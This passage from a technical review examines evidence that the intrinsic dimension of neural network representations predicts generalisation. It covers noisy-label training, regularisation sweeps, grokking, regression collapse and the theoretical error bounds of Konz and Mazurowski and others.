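| FCN-7, housing | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| FCN-5, MNIST | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 | −0.95 |
| FCN-7, MNIST | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 | −0.31 | −0.98 |

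Tan and colleagues closely replicated nine of the ten correlations. The exception was the loss-based dimension of AlexNet, where a few networks with high learning rates had very high dimensions but small generalisation gaps. Tan and colleagues could not determine why these networks appeared in their experiments and not in the earlier ones. On the three image tasks, the ratio of learning rate to batch size predicted the gap better than either dimension.

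For the fully connected networks, they then fixed the batch size and computed the partial correlation between dimension and gap given the learning rate. They had trained these networks with ten random seeds for each combination of settings, so each batch size had 60 networks. The next table counts the results over the six batch sizes, using the Kendall version. "No clear correlation" means a p-value of 0.05 or more.

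| Network and data | Dimension | No clear correlation | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-5, housing | Euclidean | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| FCN-7, housing | Euclidean | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| FCN-5, MNIST | Euclidean | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| FCN-7, MNIST | Euclidean | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| FCN-5, housing | Loss-based | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| FCN-7, housing | Loss-based | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| FCN-5, MNIST | Loss-based | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| FCN-7, MNIST | Loss-based | 0 | 6 | 0 |

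Learning rate could account for the correlation in 15 of the 24 cases for the Euclidean dimension, but in only 7 of 24 for the loss-based dimension. Tan and colleagues suggest that the loss-based dimension may therefore be the more suitable measure. But in 7 of its other 17 cases, all on the housing data, the correlation was clearly negative after controlling for learning rate. Among those networks, a higher dimension went with a smaller generalisation gap, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

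A partial correlation removes only a steady trend with learning rate, so Tan and colleagues also used a version of Jiang and colleagues' conditional independence test, which compares networks that share both learning rate and batch size and differ only in their random seed. By this test, dimension and gap were independent in 20 of 24 cases on MNIST but dependent in 20 of 24 on the housing data. The housing result does not clearly support the theory, because the test ignores the direction of the relation and most of the clear partial correlations on that data were negative.

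Networks that differ only in their seed have nearly the same gap, so ten of them per setting may be too few to reveal a real relation. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment. They trained networks on random labels and then retrained them on the correct ones, which gives networks that fit the training data but generalise badly. They compared these with networks of the same design and settings that started from ordinary random weights. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, both dimensions were higher in the retrained networks, as the theory predicts. For a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and the FCN-5 on MNIST, both were lower in the retrained networks.

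The correlation also failed when model size varied. As Tan and colleagues widened a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, neither dimension followed the generalisation gap. The Euclidean dimension instead followed test accuracy, which improved, worsened and then improved again. They trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, constant learning rates and no weight decay to satisfy the assumptions of the theorems, so the experiments do not show how the dimension behaves under more usual training. They also found no pattern that explains when the correlation fails.

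### The missing test for representations

A brief search found no study that applies a partial correlation, a granulated coefficient or a conditional independence test to neighbour-based estimates of the ID of representations. The closest is the 2019 experiment with 50 copies of one VGG-16 that differed only in their starting weights, where ID did not correlate with accuracy. The objection about small differences between seeds also applies to this experiment.

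The ResNets that Yu and colleagues used would allow a better test without any new training. The set includes four depths and three training recipes (a1, a2 and a3) in every combination, so there are 12 networks, all trained only on ImageNet-1K. Of the 66 possible pairs, 18 differ only in depth and 12 only in recipe. ResNets of the same depth have the same number of parameters, so the networks in each of the 12 recipe pairs match in size, family and pretraining data. If ID were only a measure of size, it would order the networks correctly across depths but do no better than chance across recipes.

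Twelve pairs are too few to settle the question, especially because the same three recipes recur at every depth. Each recipe also combines several settings, so we could not tell from a positive result whether ID responds to the learning rate, the length of training or something else. Separating their effects would require a grid like that of Jiang and colleagues, with the ID of the last hidden layer measured for every network.

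## Experiments that change labels, regularisation or targets

Training the same network several times while changing one setting can avoid much of the confounding that weakens comparisons of finished models, because size and architecture cannot explain a difference in ID or test error. If both change with the setting, the setting caused both changes. But it may have caused each separately, so the change in ID did not necessarily cause the change in error.

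### Wrong labels

In *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a 5-layer convolutional network on MNIST and a 12-layer one on CIFAR-10, first with correct labels and then with 40 per cent of the training labels randomly changed to a wrong category. At intervals during training, they estimated the ID of the last hidden layer on ten batches of 128 test points.

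With correct labels, ID fell as test accuracy rose, and both levelled off together. With wrong labels, ID fell at first, though not as far, and test accuracy rose. ID then climbed again while test accuracy declined. The same trends appeared on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to the way a network learns mislabelled images. Early in training, an image of a cat labelled as a ship sits among other cats. To learn the wrong label, the network has to move the image in among the ships, where it is an outlier, and the space around it needs extra dimensions to fit it in.

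The number of neighbours used in the estimate suggests a simpler explanation. The group used the MLE estimator with a slightly different constant and set K to 20 for their training method. A batch of 128 images from ten categories holds about 13 of each, so an image's 20 nearest neighbours must include several from other categories. The estimate therefore depends partly on how far apart the categories are. This effect could also have lowered some of the 2019 estimates.

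Suppose 12 of an image's 20 neighbours belong to its own category, and the other eight belong to other categories and are all equally far away. If the 12 are all at nine-tenths of that distance, the formula gives an ID of 15.8. If the network separates the categories until the 12 are at half that distance, the formula gives 2.4, although the shape of each category's cloud has not changed. The fall and rise in ID may therefore reflect categories moving apart and then mixing again as the network memorises wrong labels. ID would then follow test accuracy because both depend on how well the network separates the categories.

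### Using a rise in ID as a warning

Ma and colleagues turned the rise into a training method called D2L (Dimensionality-Driven Learning). It estimates ID after every epoch, which adds 1 to 2 per cent to the training time. When ID exceeds its average over a window of preceding epochs by more than two standard deviations, D2L goes back to the previous epoch's weights. From then on it replaces the given label *y* with a mixture of *y* and the network's own prediction ŷ:

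y* = α · y + (1 − α) · ŷ

α = exp( −(i/T) · IDᵢ / ID_min )

Here *i* is the current epoch, *T* is the total number of epochs and ID_min is the lowest ID in any earlier epoch. Halfway through training, α is 0.61 if ID equals its earlier minimum and 0.47 if ID is 50 per cent higher. In the last epoch, these values are 0.37 and 0.22.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for ordinary training, D2L and forward correction, which adjusts the network's predictions for the rates at which labels are wrong.

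| Data | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Forward correction | D2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 99.24 | 99.30 | 99.28 |
| MNIST | 40% | 68.46 | 94.90 | 98.49 |
| MNIST | 60% | 45.51 | 82.88 | 94.73 |
| SVHN | 0% | 90.12 | 90.22 | 90.32 |
| SVHN | 40% | 62.92 | 79.09 | 82.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 89.31 | 90.27 | 89.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 73.51 | 82.84 | 83.36 |

D2L does much better than ordinary training when many labels are wrong. Forward correction, which does not use ID, comes within about half a point of D2L on CIFAR-10.

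It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from measuring ID. After the turning point, α shrinks with each epoch even if ID stays at its minimum, so D2L would shift towards the network's own predictions anyway, and a rise in ID only speeds this up. None of the five methods compared with D2L used the same schedule without the ID term.

On CIFAR-10, the D2L networks had lower ID than most of the others and the highest accuracy. When 60 per cent of the labels were wrong, a competing method called backward correction, which adjusts the loss instead of the predictions, also produced a network with low ID, but its accuracy was poor. Ma and colleagues attributed this to underfitting, as a network that has learned little can also have low ID.

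### Random labels, and a rise without overfitting

Ansuini and colleagues shuffled all the labels of MNIST. A small convolutional network still reached zero training error by memorising the images, but it could do no better than chance on new ones. In the same network trained on the real labels, the estimated ID fell steadily towards the output. With shuffled labels, it grew considerably in the second half of the network and came close to ten in the output layer, which has ten units. The group suggest that such a rise across the final layers can be used to detect, without a test set, that a network has trained on inconsistent data.

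These two networks differed in their training settings as well as their labels. The one with shuffled labels trained for 500 epochs with a momentum of 0.9, while the other trained for 200 epochs without momentum. The labels are still the most likely cause, but a strict control would have used the same settings for both.

ID can also rise during training when the labels are correct. In the CIFAR-10 run described earlier, the ID of the last hidden layer dropped and then rose, with hardly any overfitting. Ansuini and colleagues had cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.005 to follow the start of training closely, and both the drop and the rise happened within about the first eight epochs. They concluded that rising ID is not always a reliable sign that overfitting has begun, and that how ID changes may depend on the architecture and the data. A rise of this kind could wrongly trigger a rule like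 D2L's, which is meant to detect the start of memorisation.

The disagreement may come partly from scale. Ansuini and colleagues used TwoNN on 5,000 images, 500 from each category. Once a network classifies well, an image's two nearest neighbours in a sample that size usually belong to its own category, whereas its 20 nearest neighbours in a batch of 128 span several categories. During training, the categories could move farther apart, which lowers the 20-neighbour estimate, while the points within each category spread in more directions, which raises the TwoNN estimate. Running both estimators on the same network would test this.

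### Weight decay and dropout in image classifiers

Brown and colleagues kept the labels correct and changed the regularisation. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 25 strengths of weight decay and, separately, with 16 rates of dropout from 5 to 80 per cent (dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step). The networks had the same design and all fitted the training images perfectly, so neither size nor training error could explain the differences in validation accuracy.

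On both datasets, the last-layer ID, estimated with TwoNN on the validation images, fell as either kind of regularisation grew stronger. Across the networks, lower ID went with higher validation accuracy. The 50 copies of VGG-16 in the 2019 study showed no such relation, but regularisation produces larger differences in accuracy than random starting weights do.

The relation between last-layer ID and validation accuracy failed at high regularisation strengths. Validation accuracy peaked at a moderate strength and then dropped quickly, especially on CIFAR-100, while ID kept falling. Training accuracy stayed at or near 100 per cent, so it did not reflect the drop either. The network with the lowest ID was regularised far past the best setting.

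Brown and colleagues explain part of the reversal with peak ID, the highest estimate in any layer, which in these networks always came after the first block. Accuracy was higher when peak ID was higher, and both fell together soon after regularisation passed its best strength. They hypothesise that heavy regularisation stops the early layers from extracting sufficiently varied features, and that CIFAR-100 suffers more because telling 100 categories apart takes more features. Accuracy also rose with the ratio of peak ID to last-layer ID, which is high when a network expands ID in its early layers and compresses it in its late ones.

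The true ID cannot rise from layer to layer, so peak ID is not literally a count of features. The brightness experiment on MNIST suggests instead that the peak is low because heavily regularised early layers remove less of the variation that is irrelevant to the label. Applying strong weight decay only to the late layers would test this hypothesis. If it is right, last-layer ID should fall without any loss of peak ID or accuracy. The group called for regularisation that varies by layer but did not try it.

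An experiment that varies only one setting cannot separate the effect of ID from the effect of that setting. If ID falls steadily as weight decay grows, ranking the networks by ID reverses their ranking by weight decay, so ID adds no information about their order.

Comparing a dropout sweep with a weight-decay sweep is a better test. If regularisation improves accuracy only by lowering ID, a network that reaches an ID of 15 through dropout should be as accurate as one that reaches 15 through weight decay. If their accuracies differ, regularisation must also affect accuracy in other ways. Brown and colleagues plot the two sweeps together but do not compare networks with matching IDs.

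### Grokking

Some small networks start to generalise long after they have memorised their training data, a phenomenon known as grokking. Brown and colleagues studied it in two-layer transformers that learned division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to zero at 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The network trains on some of the 9,312 possible problems and is tested on the rest, which it can answer reliably only if it has found the rule.

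The group trained 16 networks for 40,000 steps each, varying the strength of weight decay and the share of problems used for training. In the networks that eventually generalised, intrinsic dimension (ID) dropped suddenly as validation accuracy rose from chance to 100 per cent. The lowest ID reached in training averaged 8.53 for these networks and 16.16 for those that never generalised.

The two averages compare networks trained under different conditions, since more training data and stronger weight decay both make grokking happen sooner. Some of the networks that failed might also have succeeded with more steps. The timing within a single run is better evidence, because the settings stay constant and so cannot explain a sudden drop partway through. The ID of the training examples also dropped, long after the network had begun answering them all correctly, so ID could reveal, from training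 data alone, a change that training accuracy could not.

The drop in ID came at the same time as the improvement, so it would not have helped predict grokking. Where training data were scarce and grokking came late, ID jumped as grokking began, then fell below its earlier level. Under D2L's rule, a jump in ID signals the start of memorisation, but in these runs the jump came as the network began to generalise.

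Because the number of possible inputs is finite, the true ID of these representations is zero throughout, as it is for language models, so some other change in the distances must be affecting the estimate. The network may start to place problems with the same answer close together, which would lower the estimate in the way described above for image categories.

### Networks that predict continuous values

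In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) studied regression networks that predict several continuous numbers, such as the torques a robot should apply to its joints. They compared the ID of the last hidden layer with the ID of the targets, which TwoNN can estimate from the training set.

| Task | Input | Number of outputs | Estimated ID of inputs | Estimated ID of targets |
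|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | robot state | 2 | 3.98 | 2.00 |
| Reacher | robot state | 2 | 3.65 | 1.99 |
| Hopper | robot state | 3 | 4.35 | 2.92 |
| Halfcheetah | robot state | 6 | 6.58 | 5.27 |
| Ant | robot state | 8 | 7.83 | 7.43 |
| Humanoid | robot state | 17 | 11.02 | 9.85 |
| Relocate | robot state | 30 | 6.90 | 19.82 |
| Cheetah-run | video frames | 6 | 8.96 | 6.00 |
| Humanoid-walk | video frames | 21 | 9.41 | 14.84 |
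| MNIST regression | images | 25 | 12.76 | 8.02 |
| CIFAR-10 regression | images | 10 | 27.20 | 9.51 |

In the robot tasks, the networks learned to imitate recorded actions, mostly those of an expert controller in a simulator. In the two image tasks, the targets were random linear combinations of features that another network had extracted from the same images.

Strong weight decay pulled the last hidden layer's representations towards a flat subspace with only as many dimensions as the network has outputs, an effect called neural regression collapse. Intrinsic dimension (ID) kept falling after the representations reached this subspace, because the points then settled on a curved surface inside it. In one Halfcheetah network with an estimated ID of 3.6, the whole cloud of points needed five linear dimensions, but small neighbourhoods needed only four.

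Dong and colleagues found that the effect of intrinsic dimension (ID) on test error depended on the ID of the targets, the amount of data and the noise.

| ID of the last hidden layer | Data | Lower test error goes with |
|---|---|---|
| Below that of the targets | All cases | Higher ID |
| Above that of the targets | Few examples or noisy targets | Lower ID |
| Above that of the targets | Many examples and clean targets | Higher ID |

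On Halfcheetah with 20,000 examples, the mean squared error on test data was 0.265 for a network with an ID of 7.86, 0.352 at 6.17 and 0.703 at 3.50. The targets' ID was 5.27, so the error had risen by a third before the network's ID fell below the targets', and the threshold is gradual. With only 1,000 examples, the error was lowest near the targets' ID and rose on both sides. The effect of the amount of data is clearest on Humanoid, where the group varied it on a single task. With up to 50,000 examples, the best networks had an ID close to that of the targets, and with 100,000 to 500,000 the best had a higher one.

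Their explanation is that spare dimensions let a network fit chance features of the sample, which harms generalisation when examples are few or the targets are noisy. By noise they mean detail that differs between similar inputs and does not carry over to new ones. The CIFAR-10 targets came from a network trained on ImageNet, which responds to lighting and background, while the MNIST targets came from a network that had learned to ignore such detail.

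It is hard to say in advance which rule will apply. A sample of 20,000 is large for Halfcheetah, but 50,000 is still small for Humanoid, and the group give no general threshold.

The explanation fits Relocate and Humanoid-walk less well. Even without weight decay, networks on both tasks had a lower ID than the targets, and Dong and colleagues attribute the networks' large test errors to over-compression, the loss of dimensions that the targets need. But the estimated ID of the targets in these tasks is far above that of the inputs. If the estimates are roughly right, no network made of Lipschitz layers could have matched the targets, because such layers cannot increase the dimension of their input. The recorded actions may vary in ways the input does not determine, for example because of randomness in the controller. Test error would then be high however little the network compressed its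 representation.

### Why a classifier can compress further

A regression network's predictions are a linear function of its last hidden layer, and a linear function cannot raise the dimension. If the targets vary in five independent ways, the last hidden layer must vary in at least five, or the predictions will miss part of the variation.

A classifier's labels are a finite set of points, which has dimension zero. The network could map every photograph of a koala to one point without losing any label information. The ID of its last hidden layer cannot be lower than that of its targets, so a classifier has no over-compressed regime of this kind. The loss of accuracy in Brown and colleagues' heavily regularised ResNets must have another cause, such as weaker features in the early layers.

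The same difference between classification and regression appears in the output layers. The network trained on shuffled MNIST labels had an output ID close to its number of output units, which was a sign of memorisation. In regression, Dong and colleagues found low test error when the ID of the outputs was close to that of the targets, which is nearly the number of outputs for most of their robot tasks.

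### How weight decay removes dimensions

Dong and colleagues analyse the effect of weight decay in a simplified model that drops the network and treats the last-layer activations as numbers that training can set freely. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty of strength λ_W on the output weights and a penalty of strength λ_H on the average squared length of the activation vectors. With c = λ_W · λ_H, the best solution multiplies each principal direction of the targets by a factor that depends on its variance λ:

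factor = 1 − √(c/λ), if c < λ

Suppose the targets have three principal directions, with variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.04. If c is 0.01, the factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so the predictions are too small but still vary in all three directions. If c is 0.04, the factors are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and the third direction disappears from both the last hidden layer and the predictions. When c is below the smallest variance, the activations are an invertible linear function of the targets and have the same ID. Once c reaches that variance, the ID can fall below that of the targets.

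In this model the missing dimension partly causes the error, because the network can no longer predict anything along the direction it has dropped. This links ID to error more closely than any of the classification experiments do. However, the explanation applies only when the representation's ID is below the targets' ID, and it does not explain why extra dimensions help when data is plentiful and hurt when it is scarce.

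The group also prove that a smooth map from a surface of lower dimension cannot reach every point of a target surface of higher dimension. The theorem rules out a perfect fit but sets no minimum size for the error. For example, a curve that winds tightly enough through a square passes within a millimetre of every point in it, although it covers none of the area. The large errors in the experiments therefore depend on how networks compress in practice, particularly on the linear output layer, which cannot unbend a tightly curved surface.

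Dong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, because the settings they varied may affect training in other ways. Two findings make an accidental link less likely. The threshold varies by task, from about 2 for Swimmer to more than 7 for Ant, so any cause of it would have to vary with the dimension of the targets. The same regimes also appeared when they used dropout without weight decay, even though dropout at rates of 1 per cent or less raised ID.

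### Choosing a robot controller by the gap between two IDs

Testing many controllers on a real robot is slow and can be dangerous, so Dong and colleagues propose using ID to draw up a shortlist. Since one rarely knows in advance whether the data count as plentiful, they suggest keeping both the networks with the highest ID and those with the smallest gap between the ID of the last hidden layer and the ID of the targets. Both IDs come from the training data, so drawing up the shortlist requires no trial runs.

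They tested the idea on Cheetah-run, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot must run as fast as possible. The return is the controller's score in the simulator, from 0 to 100, averaged over 100 runs. The table covers eight networks trained on 20,000 examples whose targets had an estimated intrinsic dimension of 6.14.

| Weight decay | ID of last hidden layer | Gap to the targets' ID | Test error | Return |
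|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.79 | 3.65 | 3.352 | 28.9 |
| 0.00001 | 9.85 | 3.71 | 3.241 | 40.1 |
| 0.00005 | 10.04 | 3.90 | 3.093 | 30.8 |
| 0.0001 | 10.00 | 3.86 | 3.001 | 33.0 |
| 0.0005 | 6.43 | 0.29 | 2.377 | 34.3 |
| 0.001 | 5.45 | 0.69 | 2.210 | 55.4 |
| 0.005 | 4.79 | 1.35 | 2.435 | 27.8 |
| 0.01 | 3.76 | 2.38 | 2.725 | 14.4 |

The two networks with the smallest gaps have the two lowest test errors, and one of them is the best controller. A shortlist of the network with the smallest gap and the network with the highest ID would have missed it, because those two networks have returns of 34.3 and 30.8. The best controller also has a lower ID than the targets, where the theory predicts over-compression.

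Across these eight networks, a smaller gap goes with a lower test error (Spearman correlation 0.76) but is only weakly correlated with the return (0.14). The group argue that test error is an unreliable guide to the return, and the correlation between the two is only 0.24. Even so, the network with the lowest test error was the best controller here, while the one with the smallest gap was not. Returns also vary for reasons unrelated to ID, since the first three networks have nearly the same ID but their returns differ by as much as 11 points.

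On Halfcheetah with 20,000 examples, choosing the network with the highest ID works better than choosing the one with the smallest gap. The highest-ID network has a test error only about 2 per cent above the lowest, while the smallest-gap network has an error a third higher.

The estimates are probably more trustworthy here than in the studies of image classifiers, because the dimensions are low. On Halfcheetah and Cheetah-run, the MLE estimator and the MST dimension never differed from TwoNN by more than about 1.1 for the same network, and the same Cheetah-run network had the smallest gap by all three estimators. Effective rank, a linear measure, was much less useful. It was between 70 and 77 for the four networks with the weakest weight decay and between 3.2 and 3.6 for the other four, so it hardly distinguished the best controller from the worst.

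## Theoretical bounds and their test across datasets

Dong and colleagues found that extra dimensions raise test error when there are few training examples. One possible reason is that when data have many dimensions, a new point usually lies far from every training point. Most theories that link intrinsic dimension (ID) to generalisation start from this idea.

### Distance to the nearest training point

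Suppose the points fill a *d*-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Putting a training point in every cell of side 0.1 takes at least ten points when *d* = 1 and a trillion when *d* = 12. In general there are (1/s)^d cells of side *s*, so N training points can cover the cube only down to cells of side N^(−1/d). The typical distance from a new point to its nearest training point shrinks at the same rate as N grows.

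In the 2019 comparison of image classifiers, estimates of intrinsic dimension ranged from 12 to 25. With N = 1,000,000, roughly the size of ImageNet's training set, N^(−1/d) is 0.32 at d = 12 and 0.58 at d = 25. If the two sets of representations were otherwise alike, the nearest training point would be about 1.8 times as far away in the higher-dimensional one.

A short distance means a small error if neither the network's output nor the correct answer changes quickly between neighbouring points. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, turned this into a theorem. They assume that training and test points come at random from the same d-dimensional manifold and that the network fits every training point exactly. The test loss L then satisfies

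L = O( K_L · max(K_f, K_F) · N^(−1/d) )

K_f, K_F and K_L are the Lipschitz constants of the network, the true labelling function and the loss. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch distances. The O notation omits a further factor that does not depend on N.

Here *d* is the ID of the input data, so the theorem cannot be used to rank networks trained on the same images. The same limitation applies to a stronger result for regression with noisy targets. Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proved that a suitably sized network reaches an error of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where β measures the smoothness of the target function. They also proved that no method can guarantee a faster rate for all targets that smooth.

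*Representation Gap* (Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues, 2026) also uses the data's dimension, *d*. The gap is the average squared distance from a real data point to the nearest output a model can produce, and it shrinks as n^(−2/d). The architecture affects *d* only through its built-in symmetries. A model that treats rotated copies of an object alike has fewer dimensions to learn from examples, but two models with the same symmetries have the same *d* even if their hidden layers differ.

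### A bound for the last hidden layer

To explain the 2019 correlation, a theory needs *d* to be a property of the trained network. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, supplied such a bound for classifiers with two categories. They split the network *f* into an encoder *g*, which turns an image *x* into its last-hidden-layer representation z = g(x), and an output layer *h*, so that f(x) = h(z). They split the true labelling function in the same way, into an ideal encoder *G* and an ideal output function *H*, and assume that *g* agrees with *G*, and *h* with *H*, on all training images. If ẑ is the training representation nearest to *z*, the loss on *x* satisfies

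loss(x) ≤ K_L · |h(z) − H(z)|

≤ K_L · ( |h(z) − h(ẑ)| + |H(z) − H(ẑ)| )

≤ K_L · (K_h + K_H) · ‖z − ẑ‖

The first line holds because the loss is zero for a correct output and grows at most K_L times as fast as the error. The second uses the agreement of *h* and *H* at ẑ, and the third uses their Lipschitz constants. Averaged over images, the distance ‖z − ẑ‖ shrinks as N^(−1/d_repr), where d_repr is the ID of the representations. Konz and Mazurowski then argue that K_H is close to K_h, and that K_h is 1 because the output layer is a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This leaves

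L ≲ K_L · N^(−1/d_repr)

K_L is the same for every network trained with the same loss, so among such networks trained on equally many examples, ID would be the only quantity in the bound that varies. *IdEst* justifies using ID without labels with a similar set-up.

The simplification removes a constant that varies. An output layer multiplies the representation by a vector of weights *w* and then applies the sigmoid, whose slope is at most a quarter, so K_h can be as large as ‖w‖/4. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports that, among convolutional networks that fit CIFAR-10 exactly, those with larger empirical Lipschitz constants have higher test error. Those constants describe the whole network and not just its output layer, but the result shows that Lipschitz constants can themselves correlate with test error.

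The proof also has a gap. Its first line compares *h* and *H* at the same point *z*, which is valid only if *g* and *G* agree on the new image, but Konz and Mazurowski assume agreement only on the training images. If the encoder places a new photograph of a cat among the dogs, the network misclassifies it even though *h* and *H* agree at every training point nearby. One can repair the proof by requiring the correct label to be a Lipschitz function of the network's own representation, for new images as well as training images. But that amounts to assuming that the encoder already separates new cats from new dogs, which is most of what a theory of generalisation has to explain.

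The loss causes a smaller problem. Konz and Mazurowski trained with cross-entropy, which is −log *p* when the network gives the correct category a probability of *p*. Its slope grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so K_L is finite only if *p* always stays above some positive value.

### What the constants would have to explain

In the 2019 comparison, top-5 error varied by a factor of 3.5, while N^(−1/d) varied by a factor of 1.8. If the bound were an equality, its constants would have to be about 1.9 times as large for AlexNet as for ResNet-152.

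The exponent is also uncertain. Bahri and colleagues expect the bound to serve as an estimate, but with a different exponent. A smooth loss is at its minimum at each training point, so near that point it grows at least quadratically with distance, which gives N^(−2/d). If the network is an accurate piecewise linear approximation of the target, the loss generally falls as N^(−4/d) or faster.

| Assumed error | At ID 12 | At ID 25 | Ratio | Factor left for the constants |
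|---|---|---|---|---|
| N^(−1/d) | 0.32 | 0.58 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| N^(−2/d) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| N^(−4/d) | 0.010 | 0.11 | 11 | 0.3 |

The middle row nearly reproduces the spread in test error even with the constants left out. This is weak evidence, because the argument for the exponent concerns a smooth loss, not top-5 error, and different constants could have matched the data almost as easily. The O notation also hides a factor that depends on *d*. In a cube of side 1, ignoring its edges, the average distance to the nearest of a million points is about 0.30 in 12 dimensions and 0.74 in 25. That ratio is 2.5, while the exponent alone gives 1.8.

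Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, tested a version of the theory that avoids most of these constants. They measured the exponent α in L ∝ P^(−α), where L is the loss and P is the number of parameters, and predicted that α is about 4/d, with the intrinsic dimension d estimated by TwoNN in the last hidden layer. When they trained networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, 4/α closely matched the estimated d. The prediction also fitted a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 well. For a GPT-type language model, 4/α was about 53 but the estimated d was above 90, which is consistent with 4/d being a lower bound on α but not with equality.

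They also constructed a case in which ID gives the wrong exponent. The target was the sum of two functions of three inputs each. The ID of the representations was near six, the sum of the two parts' dimensions, but the loss fell as fast as for a three-dimensional problem because the network could learn each part separately.

In Sharma and Kaplan's experiments, ID rose by about 10 per cent from the smallest to the largest network, both with the artificial teachers and on CIFAR-10. The larger networks had lower loss over the fitted range, so lower ID did not go with better performance. Their theory does not require lower ID to go with lower loss, because *d* sets the rate at which loss falls with network size, not the relative loss of networks with the same *d*. They expect architectures with lower ID to gain more from scale, but left testing this to future work.

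Bahri and colleagues found good agreement for artificial teachers when they varied the number of training examples, but called the relation on standard image datasets "less clear". Merging CIFAR-100's categories into broader ones did not change the exponent, but adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it a lot. They take this as a sign that networks learn the input manifold largely independently of the classification task. That fits a theory based on the data's ID better than one based on a last hidden layer shaped by the labels.

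### Natural and medical images

Konz and Mazurowski tested their bounds on two-class tasks from four sets of ordinary images (ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST) and seven sets of medical scans, including brain and breast MRI, head CT and chest X-rays. They trained ResNet-18, -34 and -50 and VGG-13, -16 and -19 on 500 to 1,750 images, in steps of 250, until the networks fitted the training set, and tested them on 750 other images. This gave 396 combinations of network, dataset and training size. They estimated the ID of the last hidden layer with TwoNN on the training images, and the ID of the raw images with the MLE estimator and K = 20.

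The logarithm of the test loss typically rose with representation ID. The relation is shown in plots, with no fitted slope. The formula predicts that, with 1,750 examples, raising the ID from 5 to 10 should multiply the loss by 2.1, and raising it from 10 to 20 by a further 1.5, so the curve should flatten as ID rises.

Loss followed a similar trend with the ID of the raw images, but here networks trained on medical images had much higher loss at the same dataset ID and training size, and their loss rose more steeply with ID. Konz and Mazurowski attribute part of the difference to K_F, which they call label sharpness. They estimate it from 1,000 images as the reciprocal of the smallest distance between two images with different labels. It was typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for medical images and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for ordinary ones, because a small tumour changes the label of a scan but hardly changes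 its pixels. Adding label sharpness to the formula made it fit the losses better for all six architectures.

Their bound for representations has no such term because they set K_h and K_H to 1. It therefore predicts equal loss at equal representation ID for any kind of image. If medical networks still do worse at equal representation ID, one of the discarded constants must account for the difference.

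CIFAR-10 and CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, allow a check on the size of these effects because they have similar raw-image IDs, about 15 to 17, and enough images for a larger training set. The table gives the test loss.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | CIFAR-10, 9,250 images | CheXpert, 1,000 images | CheXpert, 9,250 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 1.35 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
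| ResNet-50 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| VGG-13 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

With 9,250 images, the loss on CheXpert was 3.5 to 7.3 times the loss on CIFAR-10, although the dimensions were nearly equal. A typical difference in label sharpness would account for a factor of 2.5. The effect of more data does not follow the formula either. For an ID of 16, going from 1,000 to 9,250 images should cut the loss by 13 per cent. It fell by 10 to 43 per cent on CheXpert and by 69 to 89 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 figures would match the formula only if *d* were between 1 and 2. The formula is an upper bound, so the loss can fall faster than it predicts, but this makes it hard to use as an estimate. The loss is also not a clean measure of mistakes here, because a network that gave every image a probability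 of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69, and four of the six CheXpert networks had a higher loss than that with 1,000 images.

Konz and Mazurowski also compared two ways of labelling one set of head scans, which keeps the dataset ID fixed. Label sharpness was 1.45 times as high for detecting any bleeding as for detecting one specific type, so loss should have been higher on the first task. They write that it was for all six networks, but in their table VGG-16 and VGG-19 had lower loss on the first task (0.50 against 0.62, and 0.51 against 0.90). Accuracy was lower on the first task for all six.

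The main weakness of this evidence for the 2019 claim is that it mixes datasets. Telling two handwritten digits apart is easier than finding a tumour, and a harder task may produce both a higher-dimensional representation and a higher loss. A trend across 11 datasets may not hold among the six networks trained on any one of them, and those are the networks an engineer choosing a model would compare.

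### The dataset's ID as a ceiling

Konz and Mazurowski combine their two bounds to argue that the ID of the last hidden layer is at most about that of the raw images. They treat both bounds as estimates of the same loss and set them equal:

K · N^(−1/d_data) ≈ N^(−1/d_repr), where K = max(K_f, K_F)

If K is at most 1, d_repr cannot exceed d_data. They measured K_F to be far below 1 and noted that dividing a classifier's output by a constant does not change its decisions.

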